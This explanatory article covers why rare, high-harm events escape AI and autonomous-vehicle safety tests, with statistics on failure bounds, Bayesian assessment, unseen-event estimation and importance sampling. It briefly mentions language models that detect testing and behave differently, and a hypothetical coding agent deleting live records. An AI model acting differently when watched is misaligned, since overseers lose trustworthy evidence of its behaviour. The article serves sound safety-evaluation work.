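# Missing tail events in AI training environments and safety tests

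## What a missing rare event does to a safety estimate

In AI safety testing, a tail event is a rare situation that does great harm if the system handles it badly. Examples include a child running out from behind a parked van in front of a self-driving car, or an ambiguous instruction that could lead a coding agent to delete the only copy of a company's records. Developers judge a system's safety before release largely from tests. Many tests contain no tail events, so a system can pass them all and still fail disastrously in use. How far off the safety estimate is, and in which direction, depends on why the event was missing.

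A simulator is a program that imitates the surroundings of the car, robot or piece of software being tested and responds to its actions. An evaluation suite, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a red-team exercise, people or other AI models deliberately try to make the system misbehave. An agent sandbox is an isolated environment where an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools, can act without touching real systems. According to *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a benchmark score alone supports no conclusion about behaviour outside the benchmark's protocol, and a simulator run supports none about the real world until someone has checked the simulator against it.

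The deployment distribution is the mix of situations that a system meets in real use, including how often each occurs, and the test distribution is the equivalent mix in the test. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a safety evaluation needs three things: a match between these distributions, a large enough sample, and evidence that good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. The match is hard to achieve, partly because the deployment distribution changes with new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits, among other things (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). An agent's own choices also affect which situations it meets next (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference between performance in tests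 and in the world the "evaluation gap", and concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way of failing.

### Expected harm as a sum

Safety engineers combine frequency and severity in one sum:

expected harm per task = Σ p(s) × f(s) × c(s), added up over all situations s

Here p(s) is the frequency of situation s in deployment, f(s) is the conditional failure rate (how often the system fails when s arises), and c(s) is the harm a failure there causes.

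*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) applies the same sum to driving. It multiplies exposure to a scenario by the probability of a crash in it and by the consequences of that crash, then integrates over all the scenarios the vehicle is designed to handle. Exposure is estimated from data from vehicles on the road, and the other two factors from simulations. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) splits the middle factor into the probability of a hazardous behaviour given the scenario, of a collision given the behaviour, and of an injury given the collision. It also works backwards from a permitted injury rate to the highest probability of hazardous behaviour a designer may accept.

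A rare situation can still matter to a safety estimate, because expected harm depends on severity as well as frequency. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) cites data on US police-reported crashes in which about 2% are between vehicles travelling in opposite directions and about 34% are rear-end conflicts. But about 3.23% of the opposite-direction crashes are fatal, a much higher share than for the common types.

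Most benchmarks for AI models don't account for severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. A pass/fail proportion effectively sets every c(s) to 1 and replaces p(s) with the mix of cases the benchmark's makers chose.

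### A worked example

Suppose an assistant fails on one in 10,000 ordinary tasks, and each failure does 1 unit of harm. One task in a million is a rare case that it gets wrong half the time, and each of those failures does 1,000,000 units of harm. Ordinary tasks then contribute about 0.0001 units to the expected harm per task, while the rare case contributes 0.000001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0.5 units. The true expected harm is therefore about 0.5 units per task, and the rare case accounts for 99.98% of it.

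The rare case barely affects a count of failures, since it causes only about one in 200. If a developer halves the failures on ordinary tasks, the overall failure rate falls by almost half, but the expected cost falls by only 0.01%. Reducing the failure rate in the rare case from a half to a tenth would cut the expected cost by four fifths, with almost no change in the overall failure rate.

Now a tester draws 10,000 tasks at random from the deployment distribution. The suite is representative, but an estimate from a suite of this size is almost never close to the true average harm of 0.5 per task. The expected number of rare failures in it is 0.005, so about 99.5% of the time the tester sees none. The estimated average is then about 0.0001, varying somewhat with the number of ordinary failures, which is about 5,000 times too low. Nearly all the remaining suites contain exactly one rare failure.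 Its harm of 1,000,000, spread over 10,000 tasks, raises the average to about 100, which is about 200 times too high.

### Too rare to draw, or impossible to draw

The tester in this example faces a sampling gap, meaning the event could occur in the test but is too rare to be likely to appear in the number of trials run. The estimate is unbiased, because 99.5% of runs of the suite would give 0.0001 and 0.5% would give 100, which averages to about 0.5. But a developer who runs the suite once and bases a decision on the result will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

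More trials close a sampling gap, but slowly. A rare failure occurs about once in two million tasks, so a tester would need to run about 200 million tasks to see about 100 failures and bring the standard error down to 10% of the true cost. Importance sampling (drawing rare cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards) can reduce the number of tasks needed. Even a run without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

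Large deployments make the problem worse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model with a weakness that only one prompt in a hundred million exposes. Given such a prompt, the model will probably do something it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would have about a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. This can happen even if the test and deployment prompts follow exactly the same distribution, because users send ten thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation contains.

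A coverage gap is a different problem because the event cannot occur in the test at all. For example, a simulator may have no pedestrians who step out from behind vans, or a sandbox may have no records that anyone would miss. If the worked example leaves out the rare case, the average comes to 0.0001 whether the tester runs ten thousand tasks or ten billion. The estimate is wrong on average, and extra trials only narrow the error bars around a figure that is 5,000 times too low.

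The omission can be nearly invisible in the overall statistics. In the example, the test mix without the rare case differs from the deployment mix by one task in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general result about scores that measure how close a system comes to failure. Two distributions of such scores can be extremely close by standard measures of distance, yet the high scores that a large enough deployment will reach can still be arbitrarily far apart. A developer therefore cannot certify a test by showing that it resembles real use overall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also finds no general rule by which a greater distance between distributions means a greater risk of catastrophe, because the risk depends on which features changed.

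Coverage gaps often arise because benchmark makers choose convenient cases. A benchmark that samples clean or popular cases may leave out rare but consequential ones, according to *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), which proposes choosing test scenarios by both how often they arise and how serious a failure in them would be. Gaps also arise when benchmark makers don't foresee a risk, and money does less to fix this. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested risks that their makers had defined in advance, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour.

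A developer cannot tell from test results alone which of these gaps is present, since both usually produce results with no failures. The developer has to check whether any sequence of steps in the test could cause the event. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

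### An event that occurs in the wrong form

A test has a fidelity gap when it includes the rare event but the event's cues or consequences differ from the real ones. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on real hardware. The suite included every grasp, but the simulator idealised how the gripper yields under force and omitted the small timing irregularities of a real controller, so it missed the conditions that made some grasps dangerous.

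In the worked example, suppose the rare case carries an obvious warning sign in the test that it lacks in real use, so the assistant fails 1% of the time instead of half the time. The estimate then settles at about 0.01, which is about 50 times too low, and running more tasks doesn't correct it. A crude simulation can also be harder than reality. But a conditional failure rate cannot exceed 1, so in this example a test that is too hard would at most double the estimate, while one that is too easy could reduce the rare case's contribution to zero. Errors in estimating the severity of a failure have no such upper limit.

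A language model may also detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Even a faithful copy of the dangerous situation then contains a cue that real use lacks.

### Reading a stress test as a frequency

Testers who worry about rare events often fill a suite with hard cases on purpose. This gives a conditional failure rate, the rate on those hard cases, which overstates the risk if mistaken for the overall rate. In the worked example, a suite made up entirely of the rare case would show failures half the time, about 5,000 times the overall failure rate.

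If nobody knows how often the hard condition arises, the failure rate measured under it is weak evidence of whether overall risk is high or low. With the same 50% failure rate and the same cost of 1,000,000 per failure, a rare case adds 500 to the expected cost per task if it makes up one task in a thousand, but only 0.0005 if it makes up one in a billion. Kaur adds that the measured rate also depends on how testers elicit harm and the rule they use to score it, so changing either one changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

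OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how its largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handles sexual content in both difficult conversations and ordinary use. On deliberately difficult conversations, the model stayed within policy 94.8% of the time and failed about 5% of the time. OpenAI also had the model write a new final reply to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and from these it forecast violations in about 0.07% of turns in ordinary use, a rate some 70 times lower. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its earlier models handled poorly, and it warns that error rates there do not represent average traffic. It repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra's tests covering teenage users, which also concentrate on difficult cases.

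Yu and colleagues propose correcting a benchmark's failure rate by multiplying it by how common that kind of request is in real conversations. They applied this to an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated failures were about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful or toxic requests. The correction assumes that benchmark requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones in the same category. If testers picked the hardest ones, the estimate will still be too high.

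A stress test is nonetheless the practical way to learn how a system behaves in a rare situation. With a thousand copies of the rare case, a tester could estimate the system's failure rate in that case to within a few percentage points. Random sampling would take about a billion tasks to include the case a thousand times. A stress test doesn't measure how often the situation occurs, so that frequency has to come from another source, such as usage logs or traffic records, and it is a guess if nobody has yet recorded the situation.

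| Gap | Direction of the bias | Do more trials cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling gap: the event is too rare to be drawn | None on average, but a single estimate is almost always too low and occasionally far too high | Yes, though the number needed grows as the event gets rarer |
| Coverage gap: the event cannot occur in the test | Too low, by the missing event's whole contribution | No |
| Fidelity gap: the event occurs with the wrong cues or consequences | Either way; too low if the test makes the event easier or milder than it really is | No |

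## What a test without failures can prove

If a tester runs a system through n trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate may be zero, or just low enough that no failure has occurred yet. The tester can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

Call the failure rate per trial p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

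(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

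The assistant in the worked example had a rare failure that did 1,000,000 units of harm. If it completes 10,000 tasks without this failure, the failure rate is at most about 0.0003 per task, and the expected harm from such failures is at most about 300 units per task. The true expected harm was 0.5 units per task, so the bound is correct but 600 times the true value. If a chat model answers a million test prompts without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per million. Over a deployment of ten billion prompts, there could be up to 30,000 failures at that rate.

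### How far a self-driving car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no worse than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

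Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. At the human fatality rate, 275 million miles would result in three deaths on average. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore complete the test without a death only 5% of the time, a fleet twice as safe about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. After a single death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

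Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% of its true value takes much more driving, about 8.8 billion miles. A run without deaths can only show that the rate is below some ceiling. To measure the rate itself, the developer has to count deaths, and counts of rare events vary by chance. If the expected count is x, the typical variation is about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. A 95% interval extends 1.96 of these errors either way, and setting 1.96/√x to 0.2 gives x ≈ 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths are expected in about 8.8 billion miles, which is 32 times the distance in which three are expected.

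Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, given a run with none | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
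| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Test driving can thus settle questions about crashes long before it settles questions about deaths.

In a 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the RAND study's assumption of 100 cars silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the study was about what a developer can show before regulators allow mass operation. Robotaxis have driven many more miles since 2016, but the record of a large fleet already on the road doesn't address that question.

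### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers knew of this difficulty long before self-driving cars. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, but the rule exempted software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the exemption unreasonable and asked whether anyone could show that software met such a standard.

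If an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, then under a simple model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

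Prior knowledge can fill the gap, but it has to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer must already be to give even odds on a million more hours without failure after 1,000 failure-free hours. In their examples, the observer had to start with a 46% to 50% probability of a million failure-free hours, so the test added almost nothing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA, then examined possible workarounds. A failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take over a million years testing one copy of the system, or 114 years testing 10,000 copies at once.

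One could try to avoid this problem by extrapolating from the improvement during debugging, but finding enough bugs could also take too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at the predicted failure rate.

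Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can easily miss this dependence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet the system would be several hundred times less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

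These results limit what a developer can demonstrate, but very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, though people knew this only from long use of many copies. A developer can demonstrate more when tests run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be checked to the aviation standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought this would apply to few real-time systems.

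### What prior evidence buys

Besides test-driving a new car, engineers review its design, run simulations and often add a simple safety monitor that can stop it. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the test miles accumulate.

When a test produces no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to specify only part of it. An assessor might state only a 90% probability that the car meets its design goal, then use whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

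Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Their design goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to be shown was that the car is at least as safe as they are. For a clean run, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities: the car exactly meets the goal, or it is very slightly worse than a human driver. Each mile without a death makes the good car a little more likely:

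odds after n miles = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the human fatality rate and ε is the goal. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence only has to multiply them by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. For an assessor who starts 10% confident, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

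With a prior confidence of 50%, the same formula gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. Raising the prior to 90% therefore reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles. An assessor who is already 95% confident doesn't need to test-drive the car at all, so the argument for its safety depends entirely on whatever justified that confidence.

Such confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier projects succeeded, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight comparable cars, each already known to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The new car would also have to resemble those eight in every way that affects safety.

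The method also can't show that a car is safer than its design goal, however far it drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. Deaths during testing count heavily too. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles to show a rate 20% better than human drivers', against about 5 billion in the RAND analysis. They needed more because the method has to allow for priors, consistent with 90% confidence, in which the good car is so safe that 43 deaths would be almost impossible.

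### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The calculations so far treat all failures alike. A developer may also want to know what share of real use consists of situations that have not yet come up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate for such problems while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future cases that will be of a type missing from the sample is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. Suppose a developer reads 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use and sorts them by type of request. If 40 types appear exactly once, the estimate is 40/1,000, or about 4% of future conversations.

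To see why this works, we can remove each conversation from the sample in turn and check whether the other 999 include its type. For 40 of the 1,000, they don't. So 4% of the conversations were new relative to all the others, which is a reasonable guess for how often the next one will be new.

A developer can't count on the estimate to distinguish an unseen share of one in 100,000 from one in a million. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) found that the estimate's mean squared error over n conversations can be as large as about 0.6/n, which for 1,000 conversations means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proved that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

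The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea to situations seen only a few times. In one set of recordings from wearable motion sensors, sorting by activity gave 14 kinds of situation, and adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer sorting, about 95% of use fell into kinds seen fewer than five times. Any dataset will look sparse if the categories are narrow enough, so such a figure means little unless the categories match differences that affect safety.

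### A heavy tail of surprises

Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing it and testing again. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, used two hypothetical cars to show when this stops working. Each car meets a dangerous surprise about once in a million miles and drives a billion test miles.

The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each about once in 100 million miles. During the test it meets every kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each about once in 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all of different kinds. Its engineers fix those 1,000 kinds and leave 99,000, so the second car's average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

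The two cars have the same number of failures, but a Good-Turing estimate would distinguish them. For the first car, almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises appear only once, so the estimate is 99%. When the failures in a developer's log rarely repeat, fixing them one by one will probably bring little benefit.

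Koopman chose the numbers for illustration, and the heaviness of the real tail still has to be measured. Older software provides some evidence of a heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also analysed a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

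The example assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining a learned system on one case might also improve its handling of related cases, which would speed up progress. But a fix can also introduce a new fault, and Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that extra training doesn't always solve the problem it was meant for. Koopman expects robotaxis to depend on remote human helpers for a long time. This works only if the car can detect that it needs help, which is hard to ensure because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

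### Assumptions that fail in practice

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a test suite's 10,000 prompts are 100 requests reworded 100 times each. If rewording a request never changes whether the model fails, the suite amounts to 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption and lets the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

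It also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers constantly update cars and AI models, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that its assessor needed. If the assessor is 99% sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the original car needed, because the assessor's strong prior belief applied only to the old version.

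Repeating the same tests after each fix gives even weaker evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which a system debugged until it passes a test suite is free only of the bugs that the suite can find. The 3/n bound does not apply to the final clean run, because that run is no longer a random sample.

Finally, the test distribution has to equal the deployment distribution. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, moving the car to a new city has the same effect as installing a new version.

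Some logs record that a safety monitor made an error without recording whether it braked for no reason or failed to brake for a real hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

Strigini accepts that the assumptions of an unchanging system and environment are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful. If the developer has too little evidence to support a safety claim even under these ideal conditions, the claim is too optimistic for real ones.

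### When the test cannot produce the event

A coverage gap defeats the bound completely. Let q be the share of real use made up of situations that the test cannot produce, and let f be the failure rate in them. Then:

failure rate in use = (1 − q) × failure rate in testable situations + q × f

A clean run of n trials limits the failure rate in testable situations to about 3/n. It gives no information about f, because the run would be just as clean if the system failed every time in the missing situations. Bayesian updating doesn't help either, because the result is equally likely for every value of f and so cannot by itself shift the assessor's beliefs about it. A Good-Turing estimate made from test data covers only unseen kinds that the test could have produced. Koopman makes the same point about simulators and closed test tracks, which test only what their designers have thought of.

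A developer can claim at most that the failure rate in use is below about 3/n + q, and must estimate q from information outside the test. Suppose the assistant in the worked example no longer fails on ordinary tasks, and its test leaves out the rare case. After ten billion clean trials, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 failures in ten billion tasks. Each failure does 1,000,000 units of harm, so a developer who overlooked the missing case would put the expected harm at no more than 0.0003 units per task, when it is actually 0.5.

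## Making rare events frequent and correcting for it

When a test rarely produces a failure, the tester can change how the test draws its cases instead of running more of them. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases far more often than they arise in use, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. It can cut the number of trials needed many thousandfold if the cases are chosen well. A poor choice can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low, and the usual checks may not reveal the error.

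### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate P is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all cases. The tester draws n cases from a proposal distribution q instead of the real one, runs the system on each, and calculates:

estimate of P = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If the proposal draws a case 1,000 times too often, a failure on that case counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average because q cancels out of the expected value of each term:

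Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x) = P

This works for any proposal that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. If q(x) is zero for a case that can fail, the sum leaves that case out. In the lecture *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) therefore suggests keeping q(x) above zero wherever p(x) is above zero.

The choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies between runs:

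variance = (1/n) × [Σ f(x) × p(x)²/q(x) − P²]

Because q(x) is in the denominator, a failure that the proposal draws too rarely can greatly increase the variance. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, so that q(x) = p(x)/P. Every weight would then equal P, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But to build this proposal, the tester would already have to know P and which cases fail.

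The weights also require p(x), which the sampling can't supply. In a simulator, the tester sets these probabilities. A language model calculates the probability of each output it might produce, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to write out the weights. For situations that arise among real users, someone has to estimate p(x). If the estimate is ten times too low for some kind of failure, that failure's contribution to the estimated failure rate will also be ten times too low.

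### How many trials it saves

Suppose a coding agent deletes live customer records in one task in a million, always after an ambiguous instruction. Estimating that rate by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means about 100 million trials.

The tester now writes a proposal with so many ambiguous instructions that the agent deletes records in one draw in ten. If all these failures have equal weights, each weight is 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The tester then only has to estimate a proportion of about one in ten, with a relative standard error of √(0.9/(0.1 × n)), or 3/√n. This error falls to 10% after 900 draws, about 110,000 times fewer than before.

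Even when the tester knows what causes the rare event, finding a good proposal distribution can be hard. Owen simulates a software project with ten tasks of random length, some of which can't start until others finish. The project takes about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average, but the weights became so uneven that one of the 10,000 draws held 43% of the total weight.

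Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. Two such overruns had occurred in 10,000 earlier plain simulations, which would have suggested a probability about six times too high.

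### Half the truth with a narrow error bar

Suppose the coding agent can also delete the records by mistaking the live database for a backup. This too happens in one task in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The tester doesn't know about the backup mistake. Because the proposal concentrates on ambiguous instructions, it makes that mistake even rarer than in real use, at one draw in a billion.

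After 900 draws, the tester has seen about 90 deletions, all following ambiguous instructions. The estimate is about one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, but the true rate is far outside this interval.

The estimator is still unbiased because rare, very high estimates bring the average up to the correct value. About one run in a million includes a backup mistake, which has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimated failure rate above 1, an impossible value for a probability. The tester will almost certainly never see such a run. Getting the standard error down to 10% would take about 25 billion draws, 500 times as many as with plain sampling.

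If the proposal never draws the backup mistake, the estimate stays at half the true value however long the test runs. The proposal has then created a coverage gap in a test that could originally have produced the event.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that this behaviour is general. With too few draws, a poorly chosen proposal either finds no failures or estimates the probability of only part of the real event. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an example in which the rare event can happen in four equally likely ways. A sampler aimed at one of them settled at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error.

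Guarantees against this usually depend on knowing how the system works. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that these guarantees can fail for AI systems whose workings the tester can't inspect, leading to dangerous underestimates that diagnostics don't detect.

### Why the diagnostics can miss it

Testers often judge whether they have enough draws by estimating the variance from the draws themselves. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this check is unsound. For any chosen tolerance, the check will very probably have passed by a sample size that is the same for every problem, even though some problems need far more draws than others. That sample size is astronomically large in the proof, so the theorem establishes the flaw only in principle. They also give a small example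 based on coin tosses in which the estimated error stayed low although the actual error was not low.

They also calculate that a good estimate needs roughly e^L draws, where L is the average of ln(w(x)/P) over the failures that occur in real use. The rule is accurate only when these logarithms cluster around their average, which they don't when the proposal covers one kind of failure and neglects another. A tester usually can't calculate L, because the average includes failures that nobody has found.

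Another common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single draw has nearly all the weight. In Owen's first attempt, 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 4.9, which revealed the problem. But the check misses the problem in the example of the deleted records. About 810 of the 900 draws are harmless tasks with nearly equal weights, so the effective sample size is about 810, which looks acceptable. It would have been far lower if the tester had drawn the case with a weight of 1,000.

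Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. They also show how this check can fail. Suppose a sampler picks uniformly from a million points, but one of those points actually has about half of the probability. A thousand draws will miss that point 99.9% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the largest has a share of only 0.1% and the check passes. The tester could catch this error by noticing that the weights average a half when they should average 1. But this wouldn't reveal a missing failure with a probability of one in a million, because its absence changes the average weight by only a millionth.

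### Mixing proposals

A tester can cap the weights by drawing some cases from the real distribution and the rest from the proposal, as Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If half the draws come from the real distribution, the mixture's q(x) is at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2.

The table applies several proposals to the coding agent, whose true failure rate is two in a million:

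| Proposal | Instruction failures per draw | Backup failures per draw | Usual estimate after 900 draws | Draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Zero | 50 million |
| Aimed at instruction failures | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion | Half the truth | 25 billion |
| Half real, half aimed at instruction failures | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 million | Half the truth | 50 million |
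| Aimed at both kinds | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | About right | 900 |

Mixing in the real distribution avoids the worst case, but the backup failure is still rare, so the tester needs as many draws as with plain sampling. After 900 draws, the tester will usually have missed it and will report half the true failure rate.

Only a proposal that targets both kinds of failure gives an accurate estimate after 900 draws, and the tester has to know about both to build it. Owen describes a study of an electrical grid that could fail in about 5,000 ways. A sampler could handle these with a mixture that has one component for each, but Owen cautions that such mixtures cover only the failure modes "that we know of".

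### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal automatically from the test results. It needs a risk score for each case, which measures how close the system came to failing, and a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as bell curves with a movable centre. The tester then works in rounds:

1. Draw cases from the current proposal, starting with the real distribution, and score them.
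2. Select the failures. If there are too few, select the highest-scoring tenth of the cases instead.
3. Fit the next proposal to the selected cases, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until failures are common, then use the final proposal for importance sampling.

The second step lowers the threshold so that the method can learn from early rounds, which contain no failures. The method is named after the distance measure used to fit each proposal to the ideal one.

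For example, suppose a system fails when a random disturbance exceeds 4.75, and the disturbance follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system fails about once in a million trials. In the first round, the highest tenth of the disturbances average about 1.8, so the next proposal is centred there. Later rounds move the centre to about 3.3, then 4.8 and finally 4.9. More than half of the draws from the final proposal produce failures, and fewer than 600 draws give a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

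The rounds can also steer sampling towards only one of several kinds of failure. Owen ran ten rounds of 1,000 draws on a problem with two independent, normally distributed variables. The method worked when failure required both variables to exceed 6. When it was enough for either variable to exceed 6, the proposal moved towards failures in one variable and missed those in the other, and the estimate was about half the true value.

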